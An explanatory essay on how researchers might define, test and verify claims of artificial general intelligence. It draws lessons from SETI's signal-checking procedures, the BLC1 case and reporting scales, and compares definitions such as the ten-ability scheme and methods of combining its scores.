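# Detecting and responding to the emergence of artificial general intelligence: methods and research programmes

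## What is being proposed and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, whereas an AGI could take up law, plumbing diagrams or a new card game much as a person can. People disagree about how much a system must do to qualify. This matters in practice because AI companies have made AGI their goal and some executives now say it already exists.

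Several researchers want to treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a scientific problem, with an agreed definition, tests, independent checks of any claim, and plans made beforehand. Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik made the clearest case for this in a short essay in April 2025. They model their proposal on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signals that nature is not known to produce.

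### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any industrial or military operation where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His test was whether a system could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, quotes his definition but omits the words "industrial or military",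 so its readers cannot see that he was worried about military uses.

The phrase spread through a second, independent coinage. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his and now one of Burnell's co-authors, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues give 2001 and 2007. Goertzel had rejected Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to existing systems, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

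Goertzel and Pennachin's book described a slightly different kind of system from the one in Gubrud's paper. Theirs had a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and could learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. These abilities may be neither necessary for a machine to replace most factory managers nor enough to make it useful in a factory.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the new term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and wanted to return to its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time, although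 the "narrow" work later helped the whole field.

People also expect less of such a machine than they once did. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The later "coffee test" required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Someone who announces AGI today may therefore be claiming much less than Minsky predicted.

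Some psychologists think the term refers to nothing real. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities and some abilities work against others. She thinks, for example, that young children's fast learning is linked to their poor planning. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means. The objection counts against any search for a single hidden quantity, but much less against checking a system for a stated list of abilities, which is all a testable definition requires.

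### Why the arrival would matter

Artificial general intelligence is attractive for science because it could take part in research in every field. Gubrud saw that once such a system exists, its owners can copy it without giving each copy the twenty-year education a human colleague needs. He also expected human-level AI systems to work on improving themselves, and to do it better than people.

Some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell points out that how officials apply them could depend on what the term means. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no single regulation can fit all the current definitions. He thinks the choice of definition could affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do: the developer, the people who compiled the training data, the user, or the machine itself.

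The oldest worry for governments is that AGI could upset the military balance between rival states. Gubrud argued that the scale of arms production and war during the Cold War had been limited by people, who tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse orders. If machines replaced them, a state could order a fully automated military into action without delay or resistance. This would be unstable between two roughly equal rivals, since each would fear falling behind and feel pressed to move early. He wrote of perceived as well as actual shifts in the balance of power, and on that reasoning a mistaken belief that a rival has AGI could do some of the same damage as a correct one.

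Policy bodies have since taken up the subject. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) comes from a standing Geopolitics of AGI Initiative at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations for the Millennium Project, Glenn complained that governments and international bodies had drawn up principles for narrow AI but given little attention to the conditions under which AGI should begin.

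### Begoli and Sadovnik's proposal

"What Can AI Researchers Learn from Alien Hunters?" appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as the last of three essays under the title *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025). Its authors, Begoli and Sadovnik, work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee. Begoli is the founding director of its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), according to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI's impacts*. Sadovnik is the centre's research lead, and his laboratory profile lists projects on AI risk, attacks against AI systems and the weaknesses of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. They therefore come to AGI from security, where people usually plan for an event before anyone knows whether it will happen.

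Begoli and Sadovnik start from the premise that nobody has a clear definition of AGI or knows how to detect it, or how to interact with it if it emerges. They do not think companies or universities will close these gaps under present arrangements. Companies such as OpenAI are trying to build AGI, but they study its safety and social aspects only "as their corporate leaders see fit". Universities, which might do the work independently, lack the resources for a sizeable effort.

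Begoli and Sadovnik argue that the risks of AGI are grave enough to justify serious preparation even if its likelihood is small. They mention a 2023 preprint whose authors saw "sparks" of AGI in an OpenAI model, as well as the large group of scientists who argue that current tools will bring AGI no closer, but they leave that dispute open. SETI began with similar uncertainty. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison worked out how best to listen for other civilisations without knowing whether any existed. The argument will not persuade a reader who puts the likelihood of AGI at zero, and one who puts it very low may still ask how much preparation is justified. Begoli and Sadovnik do not estimate the likelihood or the amount of preparation it would justify.

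From the gaps they derive three tasks.

1. *Define AGI.* SETI researchers chose to look for narrowband radio signals, which stand out from the cosmic background. AGI has no such agreed mark. Begoli and Sadovnik want researchers to fix the meaning of "general" and of "intelligence", drawing on fields from measurement science and neuroscience to philosophy, and to settle how both relate to consciousness. They report the common view that intelligence does not need consciousness, but a self-aware machine would raise legal and social questions of its own.

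2. *Detect it.* Here they want measurement along several dimensions. They regard the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, as too incomplete now that language models converse so well. IQ tests could supply a starting point for one dimension, and other tests would cover creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. All of these were made for humans, though. A machine might score very high on an IQ test and fail at much simpler things, or have abilities that no existing test picks up. So they call for new evaluations that would alert people to meaningful progress.

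3. *Prepare to interact with it.* Would an AGI be a new form of life? What rights would it have, and how should people contain it? For the process of answering, Begoli and Sadovnik point to SETI's post-detection protocols, which are rules agreed in advance for what to do after a discovery, and ask for internationally recognised equivalents that stress validation, openness and cooperation.

The two-page essay sets out an agenda more than a method. It names no test, passing score or body to run the programme. It opens by describing AGI as systems able to do "any intellectual task a human can", then asks a few paragraphs later whether an AGI really needs to do everything a human can. Read strictly, the opening description would exclude a system that lacked a single skill. The later question suggests a looser standard, which might include that system.

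Begoli and Sadovnik admit two limits to the comparison with SETI. People will have made the AGI, whereas nobody controls whether extraterrestrial life exists. Engineers will also probably bring AGI about gradually, so detection could take years or even decades, while contact with another civilisation could come very suddenly. Gradual arrival is the bigger problem for their scheme, because a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, may offer no moment comparable to finding a particular signal in a recording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, saying that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected that people would not agree even on the year. Because the machine is made by people, researchers can question it repeatedly under conditions they choose, which astronomers cannot do with a distant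 source. But the company that built it controls their access and may profit from announcing that it is AGI.

Castro also recommends the SETI model, in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, but for a nearly opposite reason. Begoli and Sadovnik fear that too little preparation is under way, while Castro fears that policymakers alarmed by talk of catastrophe will overreact. A procedure agreed in advance could appeal to both, since it would give officials grounds for acting on a good claim and for not acting on a bad one.

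### Four terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare systems. The American bar exam, which aspiring lawyers take, has been used as one. Mitchell warns that a machine that scores as well as a lawyer may not be able to do what the lawyer can, because such exams do not separate flexible ability from the repetition of training material.

To judge how good a score is, testers need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the system. If 1,000 such adults take a memory test and a system beats 620 of them, it has outperformed 62 per cent of the sample on that test, but the result does not measure its reasoning.

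A *candidate system* is one that someone claims, or some indicator suggests, is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 became a candidate in 2023, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks of AGI" in it. Calling a system a candidate means only that it deserves checking, as with a candidate signal in SETI.

A *third-party evaluator* tests a model that it did not develop and is not controlled by the model's developer. CAISER would be a third-party evaluator of a company's chatbot, but not of a model built at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the centre already probes AI models for security weaknesses on a large scale, using Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The centre would still need different tests to judge general intelligence.

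### The position in late 2026

In September 2026 executives said that AGI had arrived, with the claims centred on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. There was no generally accepted test for checking these claims. Burnell and colleagues had written in March that the field lacked a clear framework even for measuring progress towards AGI. They proposed one based on ten cognitive faculties, and said that existing benchmarks left large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks were also public, so models might have been trained on the questions. The framework comes from Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in where the threshold for AGI is set, though the proposed protocol asks for an independent party to audit both tasks and results. *What is artificial general intelligence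 (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an IBM reference page updated in July 2026, still reported no academic consensus on what would qualify.

Under these conditions, Begoli and Sadovnik's three tasks become seven. Researchers have to define AGI by observations that would count for and against it, then test for the abilities the definition names. Since those abilities may not all appear at once, someone has to track them over time and decide beforehand which results call for action. When a system is claimed to be AGI, people who did not build it have to verify the claim. They or others then study what the system can do and how it behaves outside the tests, while governments and other institutions respond according to rules they have already agreed. The seventh task, funding and governing all this work, has to begin first because the universities that might do the work independently cannot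 currently afford it.

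## How SETI checks a candidate signal, and what carries over to AGI

When SETI researchers find a promising signal, they first try to explain it as human interference. So far, that or another ordinary explanation has always been more likely than aliens. Researchers have therefore used this procedure to reject many false signals, but never to confirm a real one.

### Choosing what to listen for

In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, Cocconi and Morrison (1959) asked which channel an older civilisation near some Sun-like star would use if it wanted newcomers to notice it. They assumed such a civilisation existed because no theory could predict how often planets, life or technical societies arise. Planetary atmospheres may absorb frequencies below about 1 megahertz (a million cycles a second) or above about 30,000 megahertz, and signalling with visible light or gamma rays would take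 enormous power or very complicated equipment. That left radio waves between about 1 and 10,000 megahertz.

A weak signal is hard to find in such a wide range of frequencies, but the range includes one that every radio astronomer would know, 1,420 megahertz, at which hydrogen atoms in space emit radio waves. Cocconi and Morrison expected any society that took up radio astronomy to build good receivers for this frequency early on, and expected the sender to realise this too. They proposed listening near it, beginning with the closest Sun-like stars. Frank Drake did so in 1960, pointing an 85-foot dish in West Virginia at two of them, but found nothing. SETI researchers generally count this as the first search, according to Charbonneau (2024) in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*.

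Astronomers used hydrogen to choose which frequencies to search, and they use a signal's bandwidth to tell a transmitter from a star. A transmitter can put its power into a band about one hertz wide, and no known or foreseeable astrophysical system can do that, according to *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021). A narrowband signal is therefore good evidence of technology. The technology is usually human, so most of the checks are designed to find out whether the signal came from us.

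### The checks

The most useful check is to observe the target star for some minutes, point the telescope at another part of the sky, and then return to the star. A signal from the star should disappear while the telescope is pointed elsewhere ("off-source"), but a signal from a transmitter on the ground usually remains, because it leaks in through the telescope's sidelobes, the directions in which a dish is only faintly sensitive.

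Astronomers also check whether the signal's frequency drifts. The Earth's rotation changes the telescope's speed relative to the star, so a steady tone from space should drift slowly in frequency, for the same reason that a passing siren changes pitch. A signal from a stationary transmitter near the telescope should not drift unless the transmitter's electronics are unstable.

The team then checks whether the signal repeats. Cocconi and Morrison expected a message to run for years and then start again from the beginning, since the sender could not expect an answer within ten years. A second observatory with different equipment can rule out a receiver fault or local interference at the first. Meanwhile, the team checks transmitter registers, satellite orbits and old recordings from the same telescope for human sources.

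*Rio 2.0* (Forgan, Wright and colleagues, 2018) proposes terms for how thoroughly a signal has been checked. A signal is "speculative" when only one group has analysed it, using one instrument, "unverified" once other groups have analysed the same data, and "verified" once independent equipment has also measured it. It becomes a "candidate" only after researchers have also ruled out an instrumental cause, and it may still turn out to be interference or a natural object, as pulsars did. The label "candidate" therefore requires much more checking in SETI than in AI, where a company's claim is enough to make its model a candidate system.

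### BLC1

On 29 April 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia was recording Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for a study of its flares. Breakthrough Listen, a SETI project, searched the same recordings for signs of technology. Its software found a signal near 982 megahertz, less than 4 hertz wide, that lasted about five hours. The signal appeared in five half-hour observations of the star and in none of the observations of reference objects in between. Its frequency drifted by about 0.03 hertz per second, and the drift rate changed smoothly, as it would for a transmitter on a rotating or orbiting body. The team named it BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

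BLC1 passed the first checks. The instruments were working normally, and Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency, which lies in a band reserved for aircraft. Sheikh and colleagues tried to match the drift to cars on the nearby highway, aeroplanes, satellites and deep-space probes. A local vehicle moving fast enough to produce that drift would have passed too quickly to explain a five-hour signal. The team also considered an asteroid that had passed the Earth four days earlier and lay within a degree of Proxima Centauri in the sky, but a signal from a transmitter on it would have drifted in the opposite direction.

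The off-source check was less reliable than usual because the astronomers had planned the observations to study the star's flares. They observed the star for 30 minutes at a time and the reference objects for only five. The reference objects were also bright in radio waves and far from the star in the sky, one of them by 46 degrees. The team calculated that the short observations and bright references made BLC1 about three times harder to detect off-source, though it should still have been visible if its strength had stayed the same.

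BLC1 failed the repetition check. The team observed Proxima Centauri again on three days in November 2020, then for 12 hours a day from 29 April to 3 May 2021 with the same receiver and timing, and did not detect the signal again. This did not rule out a real transmitter, which might have stopped.

The team searched the rest of the 2019 campaign and about 7,000 archived observations and found five fainter signals that resembled BLC1 at almost the same frequency. Three were clearly still there when the telescope pointed elsewhere. The team then searched other frequencies in the original observation for signals that drifted in proportion to BLC1 and found 111. The software had discarded all of them because they appeared off-source. Of these, 36 had the same shape as BLC1, and a further search found 27 mirror images that drifted the other way. All of the lookalikes were interference.

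BLC1 and three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, were separated by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz. This spacing fits a common type of clock oscillator, the component that keeps time in digital electronics. When two signals mix in a circuit, they can create new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies, an effect called intermodulation. For example, a 2-megahertz clock mixing with a 980-megahertz signal can produce a signal at 982 megahertz, where nobody is transmitting. Such mixing explains how BLC1 could appear in an aircraft band. It seemed to come from the star because its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's movements.

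The coincidence is less surprising given that the software had searched 26 hours of recordings over billions of channels and picked out the most star-like of what may have been hundreds of such mixing products. Sheikh and colleagues showed that the signal came from Earth without ever identifying the equipment responsible. They turned their work into a ten-step checklist, since earlier SETI programmes had relied heavily on observing the target again. They also recommended watching future targets from two sites at once, which nobody had done for BLC1.

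### Two scales for reporting a find

The Rio Scale, which Iván Almár and Jill Tarter introduced in 2000, gives the public a number from 0 to 10 for how excited to be about a signal. The formula is

R = Q × δ

where Q is how much the discovery would matter if it were real, and δ is the probability that it is real. In the revised version by Forgan and colleagues, Q depends on how far away the source is, whether we could communicate with it, and whether the senders know about us. For δ, a questionnaire gives up to 10 points each for whether the phenomenon occurred and can be studied (A), whether it is something other than an instrument fault (B), and whether it is neither natural nor human-made (C). Then

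J = A + B + C − 20 and δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

so that a J of 10 means certainty, 8 means a 10 per cent chance, and 6 means 1 per cent.

Sheikh and colleagues scored BLC1 this way. They gave it a Q of 7, the questionnaire's total for a source that is as near as the closest star (3 points), that we could reply to within 20 years (3), and whose senders might know of us (1). Their A, B and C were 6, 8 and 1. The formula then gives a J of −5, a δ of about 0.00000003 and an R of about 0.0000002. But they report a J of 0 and a δ of 0.00001, perhaps because the online calculator does not go below zero. R rounds to 0 with either set of values.

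Scientific American reported that most signals people have put through the calculator also scored 0. Sheikh and colleagues consider this a defect, because the scale barely separates a signal that took experts months to explain from one that nobody would investigate further. They suggest a new scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, proposed a scale for signs of any life, including microbes. Their Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale has seven levels:

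1. Researchers detect a signal that life is known to produce.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in the place where they found it.
4. They show that every known non-biological source is implausible there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out the alternative explanations that other scientists have proposed since the announcement.
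7. Independent follow-up observations find the life behaving as predicted.

Methane on Mars shows how a claim might move up the scale. In a news report on the proposal, Science X (2021) suggested that detecting the gas by telescope from Earth would meet level 1, sending spacecraft to measure it at the surface was a step towards level 2, and sampling it in different places with a flying craft might reach level 3. The scale is meant to make reporting less "binary", according to *NASA scientists propose new 'alien life evidence' scale*.

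Readers can still misunderstand what a level means. *Life on the Edge* (2025) applies the scale to reports that the atmosphere of Venus contains phosphine, a gas that life produces on Earth. It warns that lay readers may confuse confidence that the gas is there with confidence that life is there. Scientists have not settled on this scale either, and a US National Academies review found opinion so divided that universal adoption of any single scale would be challenging.

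### The Declaration of Principles

The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body of space experts, adopted SETI's first rules of conduct in 1989, shortened them in 2010 and replaced them in June 2026. *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the first version, noted that false alarms had already occurred and that "self-serving claimants" could exploit the attention they brought.

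Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), discoverers should first verify that extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation for a signal. They should then inform the other parties to the declaration, who can check the signal themselves. Both groups should keep the find private until they know whether the signal is credible. If it is, the discoverers should tell astronomers worldwide and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, announce the find openly and release the data. Nobody should reply before international consultations.

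The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) keeps this outline but covers much more than radio signals. It calls for checks by more than one organisation, using different instruments and methods, followed by a peer-reviewed report that includes the data. Researchers should store the data in at least two places. They need not disclose their checks before confirming a discovery, but if a candidate they have already reported proves false, they should promptly say so. Institutions should protect their researchers, who may face harassment after an announcement.

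The declaration is voluntary. Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who drafted the new version, describe it in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) as best practice for the whole field and decided against asking organisations to sign it. A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) credits the involvement of more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited roughly that many people to comment on their August 2025 draft, and 30 responded. In 1989, the Academy left the procedure for consulting about a reply to a separate agreement. According to Garrett and colleagues, the Academy's SETI committee drafted principles on replying in 1995, which went before a United Nations committee in 2000. The 2026 text still leaves the procedure to a separate agreement.

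### What carries over to AGI

Repetition is much easier with an AI system, since evaluators can ask a model the same question a thousand times. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, writing in the same collection as Begoli and Sadovnik, recommend asking a language model the same thing repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining its answers, which a person would not tolerate. This exposes lucky answers but is much less effective against memorised ones, because a model that has learned the answer to a test question can give it every time. Developers also change and withdraw models, so someone has to preserve the exact version that evaluators tested, much as SETI researchers archive their recordings.

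A more serious difference is that an AI developer can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them, whereas publishing Sheikh and colleagues' checklist does not make radio interference more likely to pass it. Evaluators therefore need fresh or secret questions. They also need something like an off-source observation, such as giving a model the questions from a reading test without the passage. If the model still answers most of them correctly, its score on the full test is poor evidence that it can read.

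Evaluators can also adapt the search that explained BLC1. If a model does well on one kind of puzzle, they can try puzzles that look different but need the same reasoning, and see whether the score holds up. They should also ask how many tests the developer ran. If a company runs fifty and announces only the best result, it has selected its evidence the way the search software selected BLC1, so evaluators need to see the other forty-nine results.

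The rule that a second observatory must confirm a signal carries over to AGI, and it matters more there because an AI company can profit from a positive result and decide who checks it. An astronomer may want to be famous, but other observatories can look at the same star without permission. Under the 2026 declaration, the other investigators must agree that a signal is extraterrestrial, but the discoverers judge whether the certainty is high enough and may announce it first. Those would be bad rules for an AI company, so third-party evaluators should make the judgement, using their own test software as well as their own questions. A result that only the developer has obtained would be speculative in the terms used by Forgan and colleagues.

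SETI's permission to keep checks private applies only partly to AGI. A long silence about a signal from Proxima Centauri would probably harm nobody, but people may already be using an AI system while evaluators examine it. Telling other qualified groups before the public, the order set out in 1989, still makes sense for a claim that a system is AGI, but less sense for a danger that evaluators discover while testing it.

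The lack of a single moment of detection complicates the reporting scales most. A signal either comes from another civilisation or does not, and δ is the probability that it does. With AGI, two evaluators could agree exactly on what a system can do and still disagree about whether that is enough to count as AGI. The CoLD scale suits gradual arrival better, because a claim can move up it as evidence comes in, but its levels also measure confidence rather than ability. A report on a possible AGI would have to state separately how much the system can do and how sure the evaluators are of that.

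SETI's rule against replying has no close equivalent for AGI, because people converse with an AI system throughout its development. The nearest would be consulting before releasing the system more widely, which belongs in the response plans of governments and companies. They could study SETI's draft proposals for such consultations, but SETI has no agreed procedure for them to adopt.

SETI's choice of target is the hardest part of its method to copy. SETI looks for narrowband signals because astronomers have good reasons to think that nature cannot make them. Nobody has found a comparable task that only a general intelligence could do, and Deep Blue showed that even playing chess at world-champion level was not one. AGI researchers can still decide in advance what they would accept as evidence, and work out how well a narrow system, or one that had memorised the answers, would do on the same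 tests.

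## Choosing a definition of AGI that can be tested

Researchers need an operational definition of AGI that states in advance which observations would show that a system is AGI and which would show that it is not. The proposed definitions measure different things, so two people can agree on every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts the definitions by what each counts as an achievement. The main candidates are performance on tasks, a profile of abilities, efficiency in learning, and the replacement of human work.

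### What the definitions measure

Under the simplest definitions, a system is AGI if it performs at least as well as people at most cognitive tasks. Whoever claims that a system is AGI can then choose which tasks and which people to compare it with. For example, a model might write better than the average adult but worse than the average novelist, and it is easy to choose the comparison after seeing the results.

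In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter version, "Levels of AGI". They grade a system on its performance and on the range of tasks it covers. The performance levels are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", each defined by human percentiles, and a system at any level can be narrow or general. Deep Blue would be a narrow system at a high level. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", and thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They graded autonomy separately. But they only described the properties a suitable set of tests should have, as Aguilera Briones notes, so evaluators could still disagree about a model's level.

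Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and specified the tasks. Under their definition, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research into which mental test scores rise and fall together. The theory groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, into broad ones, such as reasoning. Above these is a general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this research.

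Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten broad abilities a maximum of 10 points, so that a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
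| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
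| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but neither scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Both also made up facts too often to earn any of the four points for accurate recall. One question on the recall test asks for Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

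Users can work around some of these gaps by pasting a whole project into the model's working memory or having it look facts up on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that long inputs are expensive and fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks. A workaround can also make a system look more general than it is. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

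A score of 100 per cent is also a higher standard than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Burnell and colleagues say that existing frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, it is hard to tell how far GPT-5's 57 per cent is from a typical graduate's score.

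In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills on unfamiliar tasks. He rejected performance as the measure because benchmark scores show skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. If one player masters a new card game after ten rounds and another becomes equally good after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided neither had a head start. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, now in their third version, to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Aguilera Briones objects that such a test may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The test's defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that ordinary people find them easy, so a system that fails them probably has a real gap in its abilities.

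OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to what many governments care about, but testing it requires deciding which occupations count, how good the work has to be, and whether it is enough that a machine could do a job or employers must have handed the job over. Small changes in wording have large effects on forecasts. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the date by which they gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance was 2116.

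OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. A company might also replace workers with a much less intelligent machine because it is cheap. For a detection programme, the bigger drawback is that replacement comes late. Employers must try a system before anyone can see which jobs it takes over, and by then the developer may have been selling it for years.

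### Adding up the scores

A definition that covers several abilities has to specify whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is 0. If the pass mark were 75 per cent, the system would count as AGI under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

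The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, punishes weakness even more. These are the results for three imaginary systems:

| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 90, one at 1 | 81 | 57 | 9 | 1 |
| Ten at 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The even system ranks last on the ordinary average and first on every other measure. The geometric mean also behaves oddly, because raising one system's weakest ability from 0% to 1% raises its score from 0 to 57.

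Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes combining the methods. All of them belong to one family of averages, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result gets closer to the lowest score. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1:

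Score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp

On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57 that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The new numbers depend partly on an arbitrary choice. A score of 0 would reduce many of these averages to 0, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is 0, but the replacement raises it to 16 per cent. A floor of 1 per cent would have raised it to about 39 per cent. Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, which is much closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because percentages from unrelated tests can agree by chance.

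Fourati argues mainly from human psychology, where abilities depend on one another and a severe deficit in one usually impairs the rest. Language models may be different, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite having no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues still accept that a severe deficit matters in practice. They say that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

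The simplest alternative is to set a minimum for every ability. This avoids the problem with zeros and makes it obvious why a system failed. But it also makes the verdict depend on the least reliable of the ten tests, so evaluators would need to measure each ability well before using it to rule a system out.

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a way to judge whether a definition is fit to settle public claims about AGI. It has five criteria:

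1. *Testability.* Could competent evaluators agree on whether a system has passed?
2. *Breadth.* Does the definition fix a range of different domains in advance, or require success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system?
3. *Autonomy.* Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. *Comparison.* Is it clear which people or what standard the system has to match?
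5. *Stability.* Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years, with a record of any changes?

A definition gets "high", "partial" or "low" on each criterion, with a written reason. Aguilera Briones does not add up the grades, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain or lose from a verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule. An interest in the outcome does not make a definition wrong, but it is relevant to whether the public should rely on that definition.

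The framework gives quite different results for OpenAI's Charter and the ten-ability definition:

| Criterion | OpenAI's Charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Partial: leaves open which occupations count and whether employers must have adopted the system | High: draws on standard test procedures |
| Breadth | Partial: someone has to select the occupations when applying it | High: fixes ten domains in advance |
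| Autonomy | Partial: requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no way to check | Partial: does not specify whether answering prompts is enough |
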